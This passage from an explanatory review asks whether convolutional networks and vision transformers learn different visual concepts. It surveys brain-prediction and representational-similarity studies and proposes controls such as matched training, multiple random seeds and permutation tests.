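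Conwell, Prince and colleagues followed this with a larger study in 2024. *Do Vision Model See Like the Brain?* (Baghel, Dwivedi and colleagues, 2026) reports that the study found convolutional networks and transformers trained under matched conditions predicted responses in the human visual system about equally well, and that the objective and the training images, or "visual diet", mattered more than the architecture. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets*, describing the same study, names only the training data as potentially more important than architecture, objective and similarity measure.

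Training data and objective are hard to separate, even in studies designed to separate them. *How well do models of visual cortex generalize to out of distribution samples?* compared two convolutional architectures trained on four datasets. For both architectures, the version trained on ImageNet predicted neural responses best, although another dataset had 3.5 billion images. The amount of data evidently isn't decisive. But a third dataset consisted of 400 million captioned images, so the networks trained on it may also have had a different objective.

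Two networks can also predict brain responses equally well without sharing concepts. One might predict an area's responses through a concept for faces and another through a concept for skin. Yang, Gee and Shi (2024) found in *Brain Decodes Deep Nets* that networks with the same architecture but different training could have very different intermediate layers, even when their overall brain scores were similar. The brain studies are therefore indirect evidence about conceptual similarity. They suggest that a large effect of architecture is less likely, but can't rule out differences in concepts that the brain recordings don't capture.

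### Differences between random starts

In *Universal dimensions of visual representation*, Chen and Bonner (2025) give more direct evidence because they tested how well networks predict one another. They studied four groups of networks, three of which varied one factor each.

| Group | Networks | Held fixed | Dimensions tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different random starts | 20 | ResNet-18 trained on Tiny ImageNet | 36,596 |
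| Different architectures | 19 | ImageNet classification | 149,743 |
| Different objectives | 9 | ResNet-50 | 43,132 |
| Untrained | 20 | ResNet-18 with random weights | 9,413 |

The dimensions are the principal components of each layer's responses to 72,128 everyday photographs. For each dimension, Chen and Bonner used regression to predict its values on 872 photographs from the responses of all the layers in another network. They repeated this with every other network in the group and took the median correlation between the predicted and actual values as the dimension's universality. A score near 1 means that most of the other networks contain the dimension.

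In all three trained groups, most dimensions scored near 0 and a small subset scored near 1, even among networks that differed only in their random start. Two ResNets would therefore differ in many dimensions, so if a single ResNet and a single transformer did too, we couldn't attribute the difference to architecture.

The number of unshared dimensions probably overstates how much the networks differ in practice. Chen and Bonner kept all the principal components and counted each one equally, however little variance it explained, and many of the smallest may be little more than noise. Chen and Bonner suggest that some unshared dimensions could be left over from the random starting weights. CKA has the opposite bias because it gives small components almost no weight.

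The untrained networks also shared some dimensions, which fits Cui and colleagues' finding that similarities among the photographs raise scores even between networks with random weights. The dimensions shared by the untrained networks matched brain activity much less well than those shared by the trained networks, which suggests that training adds shared dimensions of a different kind.

The architecture group looked much like the group with different random starts, but this doesn't show that architecture has no effect, because the two groups used different training images and the networks with different random starts were all ResNet-18s. A closer baseline would be 20 copies of one of the 19 architectures, trained on ImageNet. The median can also hide concepts that belong to one architecture family. If 8 of the 19 networks were transformers and only they shared a concept, 11 of the 18 other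 networks would fail to predict it, and it would score as low as a concept found in only one network.

### Where architecture makes a difference

Baghel and colleagues found a difference between architectures by comparing every layer instead of only the best one. They used six convolutional networks and two vision transformers to predict electroencephalography (EEG) recordings of ten people looking at 200 pictures. The two kinds of network predicted the recordings about equally well in early and middle layers, but the convolutional networks did much worse in the last layers.

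The researchers looked for the cause with two matched comparisons. A ResNet-50 trained on class labels and one trained without labels reached almost the same correlation with the recordings, 0.670 and 0.673, so the objective made little difference. A ResNet and a transformer both trained with CLIP's image-text method gave different results until the researchers kept the transformer's activations for each image patch separate. The transformers' advantage in the last layers also depended on these separate activations. When the researchers reduced each image's patch activations to a single list, the peak correlations were weaker, at 0.646 for DINOv2.

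The choice between patches and a single list affects any comparison of concepts, because separate patches show where things are in a picture as well as what they are. The last layers of a convolutional network have already lost much of this spatial information, so the gap in the last layers may reflect how long each architecture keeps it rather than which concepts each has. Baghel and colleagues also used only one network of each kind, so they couldn't estimate how much the result would vary with a different random seed.

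Their result doesn't necessarily contradict the 2024 study, which used fMRI and considered only the best layer for each brain area. Two architectures can be equally good at their best layers and still differ in their last ones. We should compare whole networks, or at least several layers, before deciding whether architecture matters.

The effect of architecture can also depend on the training images. *Computational origins of shape perception* compared convolutional networks and transformers trained with the same objective. When training showed objects from many viewpoints, both learned to recognise shape. When the range of views was limited, the convolutional networks still learned shape in nearly every condition, but the transformers didn't. Shuffling the order of the views prevented both from learning it.

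A convolutional network starts with built-in assumptions about the spatial structure of images, while a transformer has to learn more of this structure from examples. The difference between them would plausibly shrink as the training data become richer. If so, how much architecture matters depends on the training data. A study might find a large effect with a few thousand photographs of fruit but almost none with billions of varied images.

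### Controls for a claim about architecture

To show that vision transformers have fewer concepts for furniture than convolutional networks do, we would first have to train both on the same images with the same objective. Downloading trained networks takes much less computation, but they usually differ in several ways at once. Raugel, Szafraniec and colleagues criticize earlier comparisons between networks and the brain for this reason. They trained their own versions of DINOv3, a vision transformer that learns without labels, and varied its size, the kind of images and the amount of training separately. The networks acquired some representations much later than others, so two networks could differ simply because one was trained for longer.

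Even when two architectures are trained on the same images, it isn't obvious what counts as training them equally. Training usually includes random crops and colour changes, and *Computational origins of shape perception* reports that such alterations strongly constrain what transformers learn. Settings that suit a ResNet may produce a poor transformer, but if we tune the settings for each architecture, the architecture is no longer the only difference. Reporting results with both shared and tuned settings would show whether the choice affects the conclusion.

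We would also need several random starts for each architecture. With five copies of each of two architectures, there are 20 pairs of networks with the same architecture and 25 pairs with different ones. If architecture matters, the same-architecture pairs should be more similar on average. They are a useful baseline because changing the seed alone can lower similarity. When RSVC was used to compare two versions of DINO that differed only in their fine-tuning seed, their score fell short of perfect by more than half as much as the score for DINO and MAE.

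To test whether the gap is larger than chance would produce, we can divide the ten networks into two groups of five in every possible way and count how often the gap is at least as large as the real one. We can't use a test that treats the 45 pairs as independent, because each network appears in nine of them. There are 126 ways to divide the networks, so the smallest possible p-value is about 0.008. With four copies of each architecture, it is about 0.03. With three, there are only ten ways, so the p-value can't be below 0.1 however large the gap is.

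The untrained baseline should include the same two groups of pairs. Before training, two ResNets may already be more alike than a ResNet and a transformer because they process images in the same way. We can therefore measure the gap in similarity between the two groups before and after training. A gap that training doesn't change is a real difference between the designs, but it isn't evidence that they learn different concepts.

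Finally, we would repeat the comparison on several probe datasets. For furniture, one could contain ordinary ImageNet photographs, and another could show chairs and tables outdoors, to check that the neurons aren't responding to rooms. A third, a fine-grained collection of chairs with known attributes, would show whether one architecture lacks the concept or only divides it more coarsely. If transformers had fewer furniture neurons on ImageNet but not on the outdoor photographs, the difference would probably lie in how the two architectures represent rooms.
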